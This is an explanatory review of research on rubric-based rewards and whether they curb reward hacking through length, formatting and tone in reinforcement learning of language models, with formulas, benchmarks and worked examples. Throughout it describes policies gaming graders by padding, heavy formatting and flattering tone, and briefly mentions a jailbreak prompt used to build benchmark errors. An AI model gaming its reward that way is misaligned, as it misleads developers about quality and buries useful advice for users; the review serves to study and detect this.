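# Do rubric rewards reduce length and style-driven reward hacking?

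## What rubric rewards are, and what would count as less reward hacking

Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a language model writes answers, a grader scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. In mathematics and programming, the grader can be a simple rule that checks whether the final number matches the known solution or the program passes its tests. Medical advice, essays and most everyday questions have no answer key, and two good answers may have almost no wording in common. In practice, developers therefore use another language model as the grader, but training can then reinforce answers that exploit the grader's weaknesses. Reward hacking occurs when the score rises while the quality it is meant to measure stays flat or falls.

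Much of this hacking exploits surface features of an answer. If a grader tends to give higher marks to longer or more heavily formatted answers, the model in training (the policy) drifts towards writing them, whether or not readers benefit. Rubric rewards are one proposed remedy. A judge checks the answer against a written list of criteria, usually specific to that prompt, and a formula turns the verdicts into a number. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) presented the method as an alternative to reward models trained on preferences, which they criticised for overfitting to response length and formatting quirks. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) repeats the claim that rubric rewards are less prone to over-optimisation than such models.

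Training on rubric rewards can make answers much longer, even though a criterion such as "tells the patient to call an ambulance" gives the same reward for one sentence as for five. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model on medical rubrics with an accurate judge. Its answers grew to 2.8 times their former length, and judges that did not see the rubric mostly preferred the model from before this training. A patient then has to search a page of text for the advice to call an ambulance, while a developer who watches only the reward sees steady improvement.

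### Three kinds of grader

The Bradley-Terry reward model takes its name from a statistical model of paired comparisons published in 1952. Its training data consist of prompts with two answers each, one of which an annotator preferred. The model assigns a single number $r(x,y)$ to an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, and the difference between two such numbers gives the probability that the annotator prefers one answer to the other. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, a study of biases in preference models, write that probability as

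$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability of the choice that the annotator made:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^{+}) - r(x,y^{-})\big),$$

with $y^{+}$ the preferred answer and $y^{-}$ the rejected one. When the two scores are equal the loss is 0.69. It falls to 0.13 when the preferred answer leads by two points and rises to 2.13 when it trails by two. Nothing in this loss refers to the reason for the choice. If the preferred answers in the data also happen to be the longer ones, a model that has merely learned to measure length can bring the loss down. Wolfe, in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, an overview of the field, adds that a preference label lumps all aspects of quality together, so developers lose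 control over each of them.

A holistic judge is a general-purpose language model instructed to assess the answer as a whole, and it requires no preference data. In Gunjal and colleagues' baseline, the judge gives a score from 1 to 10, which is rescaled to between 0 and 1; a stronger baseline also shows the judge a reference answer. *Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a pairwise judge, which compares the policy's answer with one from the untrained model. The reward is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. The instruction can name the qualities that matter, in this case coverage, necessity and factual correctness, but the judge still returns a single verdict without showing how it weighed them. Wolfe lists a bias towards longer answers among the known faults of such judges, along with a bias towards the judge's own writing and sensitivity to the order of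 the answers.

With a rubric reward, the judge is the same sort of model, but it answers a much narrower question. In *RubricHub*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) show the judge the conversation and one criterion, and ask for a short explanation and a true-or-false value. If a criterion has several parts, the answer must meet all of them, though items after "such as" or "for example" count only as illustrations. Mahmoud and colleagues instead put all the criteria for a prompt into a single call. With either method, a developer can see which criteria an answer met and which it missed, which isn't possible with either of the other graders. The judge can still be wrong about a criterion, and the list can still describe a good answer poorly, which a better judge would not fix.

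### From verdicts to a reward

Most rubric rewards use additive aggregation, a normalised weighted sum of the verdicts. Let $g_k$ equal 1 if the judge finds that criterion $k$ holds for the answer and 0 if it does not, and let $w_k$ be the criterion's weight, positive for something desirable and negative for something to avoid. Mahmoud and colleagues define the reward as

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k \;+\; \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}.$$

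An answer therefore gains credit for what it includes and for the faults it avoids, and its score is always between 0 and 1. In an invented example, a user says they have had a headache for three days and asks whether to worry. The model answers: "Most headaches like this pass. Rest and drink plenty of water. Go to hospital at once if the pain came on suddenly or one side of your body feels weak." A rubric with four criteria would score this answer as follows.

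| Criterion | Weight | Does it hold? | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists signs that call for emergency care | +7 | yes | 7 |
| Suggests rest and fluids | +4 | yes | 4 |
| Suggests keeping a headache diary | +3 | no | 0 |
| Recommends more painkillers than the packet allows | −6 | no | 6 |

The credits add up to 17 and the absolute weights to 20, so the reward is 0.85. Adding a sentence about a diary would raise it to 1. Five more paragraphs on the history of migraine would keep it at 1, because no item in the list mentions length. An answer that gave only the emergency signs would score 13 out of 20, the same as one that left them out and recommended rest, water and a diary. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) identifies this weakness in additive rewards, where criteria compensate for one another, so easy additions can make up for the points lost on the one decision that matters.

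Other papers handle negative weights differently. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* subtracts a penalty when the fault occurs, divides by the positive weights alone and clips the result to the range from 0 to 1. The headache answer then earns 11 out of 14, or 0.79. Adding the overdose advice would lower its score to 0.36, compared with 0.55 under the formula above. Gunjal and colleagues avoid negative weights by rewriting each pitfall as a positive statement ("The response avoids misinformation") with a weight of 0.9, between 1.0 for an essential criterion and 0.7 for an important one. Li and colleagues use only positive weights, so the reward is rubric coverage, the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets. Ryu and colleagues call this recall, by analogy with a search engine that finds everything relevant but may also return many irrelevant results.

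With implicit aggregation, the judge sees the entire rubric, including importance labels, and returns one score from 1 to 10 instead of scoring each criterion for a weighted sum. Gunjal and colleagues point out that this saves the developer from tuning weights by hand but makes the reward less transparent. It could either reduce or increase reward hacking through length and style. The judge can mark down a bloated answer even if no criterion forbids bloat, but it can also reward polish that isn't in the rubric, since the score doesn't have to follow from the criteria. The method is between a rubric and a holistic judge, so results obtained with it don't necessarily apply to additive rewards.

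### How training uses the reward

Most of the experiments use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning, or a close variant. For each prompt, the policy writes several answers (16 in the runs of Gunjal and colleagues, eight in those of Li and colleagues), and the judge scores each one. The algorithm then subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Answers that score above the group's average become more likely, and those below it become less likely.

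If four answers to the headache question receive rewards of 0.85, 0.65, 1.00 and 0.65, their mean is about 0.79 and their standard deviation about 0.15, so the adjusted scores are roughly +0.4, −0.9, +1.4 and −0.9. These scores depend on how the answers compare with each other, not on the absolute level of the reward, and dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small leads. If three answers score 0.90 and the fourth 0.94, the fourth receives +1.7, the same as if it had scored 0.99. Once the policy has become good at meeting the other criteria, a single extra criterion, met by one extra sentence, can therefore decide the direction of an update.

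In the basic version of GRPO, every token (a word or piece of a word) in an answer receives the same adjusted score. An update that reinforces the sentence that earned the credit therefore also reinforces any padding around it. A reward based only on coverage doesn't penalize padding itself, and an answer that covers more topics has more chances to meet one of thirty criteria.

Two restraints may work against this drift. One is a penalty on Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of a fixed reference model, usually the model before training. The algorithm subtracts a multiple of this divergence from what it maximises, so a change in behaviour has to raise the reward by more than it raises the penalty. DeepSeekMath set the multiplier at 0.04 and Mahmoud and colleagues at 0.01. Li and colleagues switched the penalty off, as did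 *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* in its standard runs. The other restraint is a ceiling on length. Mahmoud and colleagues allowed 2,000 tokens per answer, and Li and colleagues allowed 8,192, with a deduction for overlong answers. Such settings rarely appear in abstracts, yet they limit how much growth an experiment can show, and a "threefold increase" under a low ceiling is hard to compare with one under a high ceiling.

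### RubricHub and HealthBench

RubricHub, which Li and colleagues released in January 2026, is one of two rubric collections that recur throughout this literature. It holds about 110,000 prompts in medicine, science, instruction following, writing and chat. Language models wrote the rubrics in three stages. First, a model drafts criteria from the prompt, a reference answer and a set of general principles. The pipeline then merges drafts from several models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Finally, a model compares two high-scoring answers and writes stricter criteria to distinguish excellent answers from good ones. Prompts in medicine and writing have more than 30 criteria on average.

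The dataset's medical sample illustrates this. A patient whose cast has just come off asks why the right foot turns red when it touches the floor. The rubric has more than a dozen items, including 10 points for explaining the effect of gravity on blood flow after surgery, 10 for a list of warning signs, 8 for contrasting a lowered foot with a raised one, 7 for mentioning inflammation during healing, 6 for the weakened muscle pump, and 5 for the nerves that control the blood vessels. Most of these are presence-based criteria, which an answer meets by including something. Each item is sensible, but an answer that met them all would be much longer than a doctor's reply in person.

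The way Li and colleagues build the rubrics adds to this. Their last stage only adds criteria to the existing list. Under their instructions for merging drafts, a general and a specific version of the same point stay as separate items, so one passage can earn credit twice. The instructions include conciseness as a sample criterion worth 5 points, beside others worth up to 10, but one such item has little influence in a list of thirty. Li and colleagues also tested penalties and dropped them, because a policy trained with positive weights alone scored 66.2 on HealthBench, against 63.2 with penalties included. They attributed the difference to the judge's poor accuracy on negative criteria. That is plausible, but the HealthBench score is itself a rubric score, so it gives little indication of whether the penalties had kept the answers more concise.

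HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, is mainly a test, though some researchers also train on part of it. It consists of 5,000 medical conversations, with grading criteria that physicians wrote. According to Wolfe, the criteria are specific to each conversation, and an answer can lose points as well as gain them. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* separates the benchmark's criteria into two layers. The example-specific criteria check for the many things that a reply to a particular patient might contain. The physician-consensus criteria check whether the reply makes the right decision for the user, for instance whether it states an emergency referral clearly or buries it.

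A good HealthBench score is weaker evidence than it looks when the policy has trained on rubrics of the same style. Li and colleagues used rubric training to bring a 14-billion-parameter model to 69.3, above the 67.2 of GPT-5, which was far more capable by most measures at the time. Rubric training may be that effective in medicine, but the benchmark may also reward the habit, instilled by the training, of mentioning everything that could be relevant. Some evaluators now subtract points for length on HealthBench for that reason.

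### Exploitation, and four tests for the evidence

Length, formatting and a friendly tone can help the reader. A recipe should be a numbered list, and a frightened patient may need reassurance. Bharadwaj and colleagues describe cases in which graders are biased toward these features, and their examples all rewrite a plain answer about the benefits of exercise. In length exploitation, the policy earns reward with words that add no useful information, as when "regular exercise" becomes "engaging in consistent physical activity". Format exploitation uses lists, headings or bold type where prose would serve the reader better. Tone exploitation improves the grader's impression of the writer by praising the question, agreeing with the user's assumptions, or using an expert's vocabulary to say something ordinary. A feature counts as exploited if it raises reward without a matching gain for the reader.

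A drop in one of these habits could mean several things, and so could a rise. Four questions help to sort the evidence.

1. Does a policy trained with a rubric reward write shorter answers than one trained with another grader on the same prompts? A comparison with the untrained model cannot settle this. A policy that doubles its length under a rubric has still done better than one that triples it under a holistic judge. The comparison is fair only if both start from the same model, with the same ceiling on length. Ryu and colleagues trained policies with both kinds of reward, whereas Mahmoud and colleagues compared theirs with the model before training.

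2. Is the added length useful? The patient with the red foot gains from a list of warning signs and probably not from a paragraph on the nerves of the blood vessels. One way to find out is rubric-free judging, in which a strong model compares two answers for overall quality without seeing the criteria. Another is to go through the answer sentence by sentence, as Ryu and colleagues do, and count those that are both necessary and correct. Judges of this kind have their own taste for length, so a verdict in favour of the shorter answer carries some extra weight, unless the instructions have already asked for brevity.

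3. Does the result hold late in training and in larger models? A policy needs time to discover what a grader overpays for. A measurement after a few hundred updates may catch it while real improvement still dominates, and the same run may look quite different later. Size matters too, since a more capable policy might exploit a rubric faster or might have less need to. The policies in these experiments are small by current standards: Mahmoud and colleagues went up to 32 billion parameters, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* to 8 billion.

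4. Does another aspect of quality fall instead? A policy can write shorter answers and get more of them wrong, or give up flattery and take to false precision. Factual correctness is the aspect to watch, because a criterion that asks for a fact to appear does not always make the judge check that the fact is true. Here the evidence depends on reference judges, stronger models that take no part in training. Mahmoud and colleagues used three from different companies and checked them against medical and scientific experts, with agreement in the range that human experts reach among themselves. They treat the panel as a stronger reference than the training judge and decline to call it ground truth, since judges of the same general kind may share a blind spot.

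## Length and style bias in reward models and holistic judges

Rubric rewards can only reduce length-driven hacking if the graders they replace reward length. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) tested this for the Bradley-Terry reward models of the time. They fitted a reward model to each of three preference datasets, then used it to train a 7-billion-parameter Llama model with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an older relative of GRPO. WebGPT contains human comparisons of answers to general questions. Stack pairs technical answers from StackExchange and uses upvotes to decide which is preferred. RLCD contains conversations with two replies written by a language model, one deliberately helpful and one deliberately unhelpful. Both reward and response length rose in all three settings.

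To separate the effect of length from other gains in reward, they sorted the answers from before and after training into bands 20 tokens wide and compared the average reward within each band. A weighted average of these differences gives the gain among answers of similar length. On WebGPT, this was 0.02 points of reward, out of a total gain of 0.82.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length before and after training (tokens) | 100, 230 | 203, 257 | 59, 94 |
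| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over the starting model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over the starting model, length as the only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

The 2% figure is somewhat uncertain because answers on WebGPT grew so much that few of the new ones fell into the same length bands as the old ones. In a run with three times the KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer together, the share was 15%. The Stack result probably looks better than it should, because answers there were already near the length limit before training and had little room to grow.

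The last row of the table comes from a second experiment, in which Singhal and colleagues replaced the learned reward model with a reward based only on closeness to a target length $L$, $1 - |\text{len}(y)/L - 1|$. Simulated annotators, a set of prompted OpenAI models, then compared the results with the starting model. The policy trained on length alone did about as well as the one trained with the reward model learned from human preferences. Any preference the annotators have for long answers can't fully explain this. On WebGPT, picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave 141 tokens on average and a win rate of 48%, while the length-trained policy won 56% of comparisons with 118 tokens. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty ruled out easy ways of getting longer, such as repetition, and pushed the policy towards more descriptive text.

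Singhal and colleagues also tried strengthening the KL penalty, deducting reward for length and removing overlong answers from the PPO updates. These changes usually produced shorter answers than ordinary PPO, but never as short as the starting model's, and reward was always lower. Some runs failed to learn at all. The bias came from the reward models, whose scores correlated with length at between 0.55 and 0.72. When the researchers balanced the WebGPT data so that longer answers no longer won more often, the correlation vanished, but the reward model had relied so heavily on length that its accuracy on new pairs fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely above chance. On RLCD the same balancing left the correlation almost unchanged, at 0.62, so imbalanced data isn't the only source of the bias.

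### Why more optimisation can lower quality

A bias in the grader might waste some of the training effort or, more worryingly, push quality below what the policy had already reached. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) set out to measure when this happens. Collecting human ratings at every stage of training would have cost too much, so they replaced the human raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold model. They trained smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's choices between pairs of answers. They then trained the policy against a proxy and used the gold model to score the outcome.

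The gold score rose at first, reached a peak and then declined, while the proxy score kept climbing. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence between the current policy and the initial one, the gold score under reinforcement learning followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d^{*} = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, and the score is back at its starting value at $e \cdot d^{*}$. A run that travels 2.7 times as far as it should have therefore loses everything it gained. Larger proxies, and proxies with more training data, gave higher gold scores, but *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the original work identified no explicit law for the effect of data size.

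Two secondary results from Gao and colleagues bear on rubric training. First, a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, and did not let the policy reach a better score at a given KL distance. They warn that this could depend on their settings. If it holds more widely, the penalties in the rubric experiments limit how much damage a run can do but don't fix the flaw in the reward. Second, a policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL distance and it exploited the proxy to about the same extent. This gives some reason to doubt that larger policies hack faster, although both models are tiny by 2026 standards.

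Random error in the proxy would not produce such a curve. If the proxy equals true quality plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions, the expected true quality rises with the proxy score at the rate

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\text{quality})}{\operatorname{Var}(\text{quality}) + \operatorname{Var}(\text{noise})}.$$

When true quality and noise have equal variances, half of each apparent gain is real. The real share is never negative, so under this model true quality can rise less than the score suggests but cannot fall. Gao and colleagues conclude that the decline must have some other cause, or that the noise is not distributed as the model assumes. A preference for length could be one such cause, since it favors longer answers on every prompt and a policy can learn to exploit it. However, their setup is poorly suited to detecting this bias, because if the gold model also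 scored long answers too highly, padding would have counted as an improvement.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model, but it has the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits DPO and related methods, with win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold score. Adding a length correction to the training objective did not remove the decline and may have made it worse. A grader that no longer rewards length can still have other weaknesses for a policy to exploit.

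### Taking length out of a judge's win rate

Holistic judges also favor longer answers. AlpacaEval is a benchmark of 805 instructions in which a version of GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model and reports how often the model wins. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) compared the baseline model's ordinary answers with answers the same model gave when instructed to be more or less detailed. The model won 22.9% of comparisons when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible.

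Their remedy is a regression that predicts the judge's verdict from three things: which model wrote the answer, how much longer it was than the baseline's, and how hard the instruction is. For a model $m$, a baseline $b$ and an instruction $x$,

$$P(m \text{ wins}) = \sigma\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m - \theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi\,\tanh\frac{\ell_m - \ell_b}{s}}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big),$$

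where $\ell_m$ and $\ell_b$ are the two lengths and $s$ is the standard deviation of their difference. The hyperbolic tangent flattens out, so the hundredth extra sentence counts for less than the first. After fitting the coefficients, one sets the length term to zero and averages the predictions over all instructions. The result estimates how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

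In a hypothetical case, the model term is −0.4, the length coefficient is 0.8, the instruction term is omitted, and the answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The length term is then 0.8 × 0.76, or about 0.61, and the predicted win rate is 55%. Removing the length term lowers the predicted win rate to 40%, so the model no longer beats the baseline.

On the real leaderboard, the correction narrowed the baseline's range from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6%. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were just over half as long as the baseline's, rose from 15.8% to 30.2% and climbed 20 places. Claude 3 Opus climbed five. Open models trained on human preferences lost the most, as one would expect if their developers had been optimising, knowingly or not, for a judge that favoured longer answers. The leaderboard's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where users vote between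 two anonymous models, rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models.

Many experiments on rubric rewards report length-controlled win rates, which have several limits. The regression behind them removes everything that correlates with length, including useful information. It also has to extrapolate when a policy almost always writes more than the baseline, because few answers are then of equal length. It does not correct for lists, bold type or tone. Length-controlled win rates can also still be gamed to a degree. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) moved one model's rate between 23% and 29% just by asking for different lengths.

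### Correct but plain against wrong but polished

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests the grader directly, using prompts paired with one correct answer and one that contains an error. In the chat part, GPT-4o writes the correct answer and then, under a jailbreak prompt, inserts factual mistakes into it. Human annotators check both versions. In one example, the wrong answer differs by a single word, attributing Schrödinger's cat to quantum entanglement instead of superposition. One reward model gave the correct sentence 4.48 and the wrong one 4.47. Adding a closing clause about "the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics" to the wrong sentence raised its reward to 4.66.

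GPT-4o then writes each answer in three styles: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. The grader compares every style of the correct answer with every style of the wrong one, which makes nine comparisons per prompt. Three are "hard" because the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. In chat, for example, the correct answer can be 40 tokens long while the wrong one is 406, or 489 with formatting. In the three "easy" comparisons, the correct answer has the more elaborate style, and in the three "normal" ones, the styles match.

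Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, a Bradley-Terry model, had the best average of the nearly 40 graders. It was right in 89.0% of easy comparisons, 74.7% of normal ones and 46.6% of hard ones, which is worse than guessing. In mathematics its hard accuracy was 28.4%. The gap between easy and hard accuracy, 42 points for Skywork, is a better sign of style bias than hard accuracy alone, because a grader that always picked the plainer answer would score 100% on hard pairs and 0% on easy ones. SOLAR-10.7B, another of the graders, leans toward plainer answers, scoring 69.4% on hard pairs and 57.5% on easy ones.

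Liu, Yao and colleagues also examined Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, a model that returns separate scores for correctness and verbosity. It loosely resembles a rubric that uses the same few criteria for every prompt. Its correctness score separated good answers from bad ones in the safety part. In mathematics and code, the scores for the two groups overlapped heavily, so scoring correctness separately does not help much when the grader cannot recognise it.

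Newer graders score higher on RM-Bench. *C2* (Kawabata and Sugawara, 2026) reports an overall score of 81.3% for a judge built on Qwen3-8B that reasons in writing before it chooses. Skywork had scored 70.1% two years earlier. The paper also reports that, without a rubric, the judge was right on 61.0% of 300 hard pairs, and a similar judge built on Tulu3-8B was right on 50.3%. These pairs are not a random sample, so the results are not directly comparable with the 46.6% from 2024, but style clearly still misled graders of this size. RM-Bench covers only length and Markdown as a whole, so it does not separate the effects of bold type and lists or test the effect of a confident tone.

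### Whether a rubric steadies the grader

Kawabata and Sugawara first had the judge write its own rubric before comparing two answers. On the 300 hard pairs, this barely changed accuracy, which was 48.3% for Tulu3 and 62.4% for Qwen3. They then had GPT-5 rate several rubrics for each pair. With the rubrics that GPT-5 rated highly, accuracy rose to 58.5% and 74.7%. With the poorly rated ones, it fell to 39.6% and 49.3%, well below the result with no rubric. GPT-5's ratings took into account how well a rubric separated the better answer from the worse one, so part of this pattern comes from how the rubrics were selected. The harm from bad rubrics still matters, because the judge had often been right before it read them.

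The proposed method, C2, trains the judge to detect misleading rubrics. For each preference pair, a model writes 16 rubrics, and the procedure measures how far each one shifts the judge towards the answer labelled as preferred. The most helpful and the most misleading rubric become training examples. DPO trains one model to write helpful rubrics, and GRPO trains a second to label a rubric as helpful or misleading before choosing between the answers. If the second model labels a rubric as misleading, the system discards that rubric and judges without one.

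The abstract reports gains of up to 6.5 points on RM-Bench and 6.0 points in length-controlled win rate over a reasoning judge using the same preference data. The two figures are for different models.

| Base model | RM-Bench, judge without rubric | RM-Bench, C2 | Length-controlled win rate after DPO, judge without rubric | Length-controlled win rate after DPO, C2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu3-8B | 64.9 | 65.6 | 19.0 | 25.0 |
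| Qwen3-8B | 81.3 | 87.8 | 38.2 | 40.9 |

On Qwen3, the judge became much more resistant to style bias, and the policy that learned from it gained 2.7 points. On Tulu3, the judge improved by less than a point on RM-Bench, but the policy gained 6.0 points. Kawabata and Sugawara attribute the smaller gain on Qwen3 to the low diversity of that model's answers, which leaves even a good judge little to choose from. Reduced style bias can't explain the policy gains, because the larger gain came with the judge whose resistance to style had hardly changed.

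These results are also difficult to apply to rubric rewards because the model that writes the rubric in C2 sees both answers first, whereas in policy training the rubric normally exists before the policy has written anything. A strong rubric writer in C2 can therefore pass its own verdict to the judge as criteria. When the much larger Qwen3-32B wrote the rubrics, the Tulu3 judge's score on RM-Bench rose from 64.9% to 77.7%, and it's hard to tell how much of that gain came from having criteria and how much from the larger model's own judgment of the answers.

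Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *OpenRubrics*, come closer to that situation. They give a model a preferred and a rejected answer, have it write criteria that explain the difference, and keep only the rubrics that lead to the right choice. They use these rubrics to train a generator that takes only the prompt, and a judge, Rubric-RM, that compares two answers using the generated rubric. Rubric-RM averages 70.1 across their benchmarks, 8.4 points above the best rubric-free judge of similar size. Most of that lead comes from tests of explicit instructions, such as a limit on the number of paragraphs. On the chat part of RM-Bench, the lead is 1.5 points.

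*Rubric-Arrow* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) trains the rubric generator and the judge in alternation. The judge scores each answer separately and adds up the criteria, much as an additive reward does. It uses the difference between the probabilities it assigns to "true" and "false", which produces fewer ties than a yes or no. Rubric-Arrow does slightly better on the same test.

| Grader | Uses a rubric | Accuracy on RM-Bench, chat part (%) |
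|---|---|---|
| RM-R1, 7B | no | 64.2 |
| Rubric-RM, 8B | yes | 65.7 |
| Rubric-Arrow, 8B | yes | 67.8 |
| Small commercial model, direct verdict | no | 67.2 |
| Small commercial models, rubric and then verdict | yes | 67.9 |
| RM-R1, 32B | no | 75.3 |

RM-Bench's table of statistics lists only 129 prompts in the chat part, so 1.5 points correspond to about two prompts. A larger judge without a rubric does better than any of the small judges with one. The commercial models gained almost nothing from a rubric here, although a rubric raised their scores from 13.2% to 42.5% on a test of precise instructions. When Jiang and colleagues had the same commercial models score each answer separately against the rubric with yes-or-no verdicts, accuracy on the chat part dropped to 37.8%. Ties probably explain much of the drop, because two answers that meet the same criteria get the same score. Most rubric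 rewards in training use this kind of verdict.

The case for rubrics is strongest when the prompt states what matters. Liu, Xu and colleagues describe a request for a character sketch in fewer than two paragraphs. Two rubric-free judges chose the longer answer, which broke the limit, and praised its detail, while Rubric-RM checked the limit first and chose the other. Most prompts contain no such rule, so the grade depends on the criteria the generator writes. In an example from Jiang and colleagues, those criteria introduced a preference for style. A user asked about the difference between birding and bird watching, and a competing rubric method produced criteria about conciseness, clear organisation and a neutral tone. An inaccurate answer met most of them and won, even though the judge had marked it as inaccurate on a separate item.

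*Beyond Rubrics* (2026) reports that Rubric-RM scored higher on two general reward-model benchmarks when it did not see its rubrics. The 8-billion-parameter version averaged 81.4 without rubrics and 76.9 with them on RewardBench, and 55.9 without and 54.4 with them on RewardBench 2. On the factuality part of RewardBench 2, adding rubrics lowered the score more, from 50.7 to 43.9. This is only one family of judges, but a judge working from a list may well check less carefully whether the answer is true.

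### From a fixed test to a policy in training

Jiang and colleagues also used several of these graders as the reward for GRPO, which gives an early indication of how the graders' biases carry over to trained policies. Each run started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which won 33.5% of AlpacaEval comparisons before training, or 36.2% after length correction. Training with the rubric-free judge RM-R1 raised the raw win rate to 53.2% but the corrected rate only to 42.7%, so much of the apparent gain came from length. With Rubric-Arrow, a trained rubric judge, the rates were 50.9% and 49.3%. This was the best corrected result in the comparison, and it supports using rubrics. However, Skywork, a reward model without a rubric, reached 45.6% after correction, ahead of another trained rubric judge at 42.4%.

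Jiang and colleagues also report results for OnlineRubrics, another method that trains the same model on rubric rewards. Its raw win rate is 55.0%, but its length-controlled win rate is 30.4%, lower than before training. They copied this result from earlier work, so the training conditions may differ. Still, it shows that a very large length effect can occur even when the reward includes a rubric.

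RM-Bench could not have shown any of this. Language models, mainly GPT-4o, wrote its wrong answers in 2024 without reference to any particular grader, and each prompt has six fixed answers. A policy in training writes new answers after every update and moves towards whatever scored well. In a run of 500 updates, with 64 prompts per update and 16 answers per prompt, the grader scores more than half a million answers. If only one in a thousand exploits a flaw in the grader, a fixed test will probably miss the flaw, and training will make such answers more common.

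Some graders fail even under best-of-$N$ selection, a much weaker form of search than reinforcement learning. The policy is left unchanged and writes $N$ answers, and the one the grader scores highest is kept. Jiang and colleagues tested this on 100 WildBench prompts, using a stronger model to score the chosen answers. With Skywork and Rubric-RM, quality began to fall once $N$ passed 8. Rubric-Arrow showed no such decline, though the stronger model also scored with rubrics, which may have favoured it. By the formula that Gao and colleagues use, choosing the best of eight gives a KL divergence of $\log 8 - 7/8$, or about 1.2, and the divergence grows only with the logarithm of $N$. Under reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, it grows roughly with the square of the number of steps.

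Rubric-RM beat every rubric-free judge of its size in average score on the fixed tests. Deliberately editing answers, as *ProRubric* does, can uncover some of a reward's weaknesses before training, but comparing how fast two rewards break down requires training policies against both, as *Chasing the Tail* did with rubric and Bradley-Terry rewards.

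## The first favourable results: checklist feedback and Rubrics as Rewards

Two papers from July 2025 presented early evidence for training on written criteria. Both compared a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with a rubric reward to the same model trained with rubric-free graders, and the rubric-trained version scored higher on most tests. Neither paper reports how long the resulting answers were, so any claim that these rubrics reduced length or style hacking rests on indirect evidence, mainly scores that correct for length and a benchmark on which padding does not raise the score.

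### From an instruction to a preference pair

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) builds checklists for instructions from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between users and chatbots. Each checklist is a rubric made of yes-or-no questions, such as "Is the generated text in Spanish?", and each question has an importance weight of up to 100. A language model can extract the checklist directly from the instruction, but the researchers had more success with another method. Four Qwen models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, first answer the instruction with varying success, and a 72-billion-parameter model then lists the ways an answer can fail. When the researchers compared the two kinds of checklist by hand on 50 instructions, they preferred the ones drawn from sample answers 56% of the time and the directly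 extracted ones 38%.

They made checklists for 130,000 instructions in this way. For each instruction, the policy (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in the main runs) wrote two answers. The 72-billion-parameter judge scored each answer from 0 to 100 on every item 25 times, and the researchers averaged the scores. When code could check an item exactly, such as a required keyword, a program also gave a score of 0 or 100, which counted as much as the judge's average. The answer's final score was the weighted mean over all items.

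One example in the checklist feedback paper is a request to translate a greeting into Spanish. The program accepted both a correct translation and gibberish. With the checklist, the judge gave the translation 95 and the gibberish 0, but without a checklist it gave both full marks.

The higher-scoring answer then becomes the preferred one in a training pair. Viswanathan and colleagues kept the 40% of pairs whose answers differed most on at least one item and trained on them with direct preference optimisation (DPO). For a preferred answer $y^{+}$ and a rejected answer $y^{-}$, DPO minimises

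$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^{+}\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^{+}\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^{-}\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^{-}\mid x)}\right]\right),$$

where $\pi$ is the policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ a frozen copy of the starting model. This is the Bradley-Terry loss again, except that the change in an answer's log-probability, multiplied by $\beta$, takes the place of its reward. At the start of training both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a common choice, doubling the probability of the preferred answer and halving that of the rejected one brings the loss down only to 0.63, so the pressure to separate them continues. A larger $\beta$ satisfies the loss with a smaller departure from the starting model.

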